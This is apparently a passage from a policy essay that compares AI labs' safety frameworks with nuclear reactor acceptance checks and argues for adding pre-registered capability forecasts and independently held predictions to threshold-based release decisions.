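An AI developer could follow up a mismatch with the same steps reactor engineers use. It would also have to keep the original prediction, because a prediction revised after the result is known adds nothing to the error record.

The harder part is giving someone the power to say no. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose. In some circumstances Anthropic must have an outside organisation review the report, but the reviewers can only publish their disagreements and do not make the decision.

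Anthropic also commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. It can also pause in other cases, and recently did. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A developer can therefore withhold its own approval. But Anthropic chose the pause and can choose to end it, whereas a plant operator whose reactor fails an acceptance criterion has to satisfy rules that it did not write alone.

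Outsiders are getting more access to AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, has begun working with some. Such evaluators could confirm that a prediction was fixed before the test and that nobody adjusted the test afterwards, both of which are almost impossible to verify from outside. They would still need the authority to delay a release. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but developers do not need its approval before release.

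### Do current frameworks use thresholds or predictions?

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the EU code, rely mainly on thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards, whether or not anyone expected the model to reach it. Two of the four documents also make limited use of forecasts.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, came closest to a numerical prediction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Tests had to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a model passed, a later model with up to six times its effective compute was also supposed to stay below the dangerous level. Setting this buffer requires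 a forecast of what a model with six times the effective compute could do.

Anthropic could not make that forecast reliably. When it reviewed the first year, it found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. In October 2024 it dropped the figure and asked for informal estimates of the effect of further scaling and research. It wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later, but that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

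Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, calls for strong arguments that a model is safe. It does not list the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic thinks it cannot yet specify the right ones in advance. One threshold involves a comparison with an expected value. Anthropic will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if capabilities advance at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation is a large part of the cause, and that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

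In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, with a factor of 3 each from more compute and better algorithms. At twice that rate, two years' progress happens in one, so the factor is 9 × 9 = 81. This resembles a review criterion, with an expected value, a tolerance and a search for the cause. But the tolerance is very wide, and it applies only to the total. If AI doubled the speed of research while a shortage of chips halved it, the total would stay at 9 and the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic confirmed this reading in July 2026, because the two effects might continue to cancel. They might also stop cancelling, as the errors in the reactor codes did when a new design changed their balance. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

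OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few areas of capability, including biology and chemistry, and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. OpenAI (2023) listed forecasting among the processes in the first version, alongside tracking and evaluating risks. The 2025 version does not make release depend on whether a model matches a forecast. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach and added a second document that relates its practices to Californian and EU law.

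In August 2026, OpenAI applied a threshold to Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A threshold was suitable for this decision because the safeguards a model needs depend on what it can do, not on what anyone expected. A forecast made before the tests would have shown whether the jump in capabilities was in line with the training or a sign that OpenAI's understanding of its models was wrong.

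Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also built around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. In the 2025 versions, the company set alert thresholds below these levels to flag a model that might reach one before the next round of tests. Setting such a threshold requires estimating how much capability will grow between rounds, so it involves a forecast even if nobody writes one down. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest changes but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

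The EU code is the only one of the four that explicitly requires forecasts. Developers define tiers of risk, usually in terms of capabilities, and decide whether a model is acceptable using a safety margin for uncertainty. They must also estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to justify it. A missed forecast does not by itself block a release, but regulators could still build an error record with little effort by comparing these estimates with what happened. If a developer expected to reach a tier in 2029 and reached it in 2027, regulators could ask it to explain the difference.

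### Proposals to make prediction the standard

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou and colleagues argue that developers should prioritize predictability over performance, because people can trust and control a system only if they can anticipate where it will succeed and fail. One of their tools is an assessor, a separate model trained on records of which tasks an AI system got right. Before the system attempts a new task, the assessor estimates the system's chance of success, and a user can choose another option if that chance is too low.

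An assessor works at a finer scale than a start-up test because it makes a prediction for each task rather than for the model as a whole. It therefore collects prediction errors quickly. A thousand tasks give a thousand comparisons, although all of them concern the same model. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues rated tasks on 18 scales, most of them for the knowledge or kind of reasoning a task demands, and used the ratings to predict individual answers. This partly explains why results on tested tasks should carry over to untested ones. If a model handles a certain level of logical reasoning in tested tasks, it should handle that level in an untested task. The argument is much weaker for behaviour such as deception, because a willingness to deceive is not a demand that a task makes.

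The latest proposal, made by Pachocki in November 2026, again uses loss. It would set "common limits" for the industry, based on perplexity (another way of expressing loss) and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One advantage of using loss is that developers can forecast it before training, so they would know whether a planned run was likely to cross a limit.

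Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when loss on OpenAI's data falls to about 0.68–0.70, but he does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. Developers could therefore use the limit as a point to pause and examine the model, but they would have no predicted capability to compare their results against.

The quantity also needs a better definition before several companies can share it. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another's into 180 tokens with an average loss of 0.65. Both totals are 117, so the models predict the passage equally well, yet only the second appears to have crossed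 a limit of 0.70. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Companies would also have to use the same text, and it would have to be text that none of the models had trained on.

### Objections

The check would need a danger limit as well as a range around the prediction, because a model can be both predictable and dangerous. If the forecast and the score are both 85, the developer understands the model well but still should not release it without stronger safeguards. The accurate forecast is still useful, because the developer learns months earlier that it will need those safeguards.

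Developers might also choose wide tolerances, since a check that never fails is convenient. In the reactor industry, Kewaunee doubled two of its limits soon after a start-up had exceeded them, though it had a fair case for doing so. Calculating the tolerance from a published error record would leave less room for choice. For example, if a developer's ranges should contain 95% of results but the last 60 results all fell in the middle third of their ranges, the ranges are too wide. A regulator could also refuse any tolerance that includes the danger mark. Neither rule stops a developer from adjusting the measurement instead, for instance by improving the test set-up only until the score matches the prediction. An evaluator who does not know the prediction would be less tempted to do that.

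The objection that models change too fast for a record to build up is harder to answer. A plant refuels with much the same kind of fuel each time, while AI developers keep changing their training methods. Frequent releases help because each one adds a comparison between predicted and measured values, but a new training method can make the old comparisons irrelevant. For a model trained that way, a tolerance that reflected the actual uncertainty would be too wide to exclude danger, so the check would fail regardless of the test results. The developer could then proceed as operators did with the first HTTR core, in small steps that remain safe if the prediction is wrong. This might mean widening access gradually and comparing the results at each stage with a new forecast.

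Finally, other methods may serve better. A threshold test is simpler and needs no error record. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, can draw on many kinds of evidence. If the only question is whether a model has a certain capability, and the test is sound, the measured score is enough to answer it and a prediction adds little. Predictions matter more when the test is in doubt or the argument extends to things nobody has measured, and they can then form part of a safety case. For example, Anthropic's argument from its experience with earlier models would be more convincing if forecasts based on those models had repeatedly been right. Frameworks should therefore keep their thresholds and add predictions to them.

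### Checks that developers could try now

An acceptance check would best begin with two close versions of one model, where a small update is supposed to leave most abilities unchanged. Suppose a developer runs both versions on the same 800 tasks, and exactly one of the two succeeds on 80 of them. If the update made no difference, each version should succeed on about half of those 80, and the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of √80 / 800, or 1.1 percentage points. With a separate set of 800 tasks for each version, the standard error would be about 2.3 points for scores near 70%. A 3-point change would therefore stand out only if both versions ran the same tasks.

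A check like this could expose gross errors, such as corrupted training data, the wrong version of the model or a fault in the test software. These are roughly equivalent to fuel with the wrong enrichment in a reactor. The check would reveal little about how dangerous the model is, since the older version could have the same hidden faults.

Before a training run, developers could also commit to a forecast of the loss and decide how large a deviation will make them stop and look for the cause. They can base this tolerance on their own past runs. The check would let them catch a problem in the run, or a training method that works differently at the new scale, before they have a finished model to test.

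For behaviour in ordinary chats, OpenAI's deployment simulation supplies predicted rates. The company could register them before release, open the model to a small share of users, and widen access only when the observed rates are acceptably low and close enough to the predictions. If the tolerance were a factor of two, 5 of the 20 rates for GPT-5.4 would have needed investigation, so the first checks would take a lot of staff time. OpenAI should also compare each prediction with the simple assumption that nothing has changed. Regulators have some interest in such data. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the European Commission's AI Office discussed in July how information on models' behaviour in real use could complement tests before release.

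An acceptance check for AI would require someone other than the forecaster to hold the sealed predictions, but it would not require a new theory of AI. Embedded evaluators could hold the predictions as soon as a company agrees to let them.
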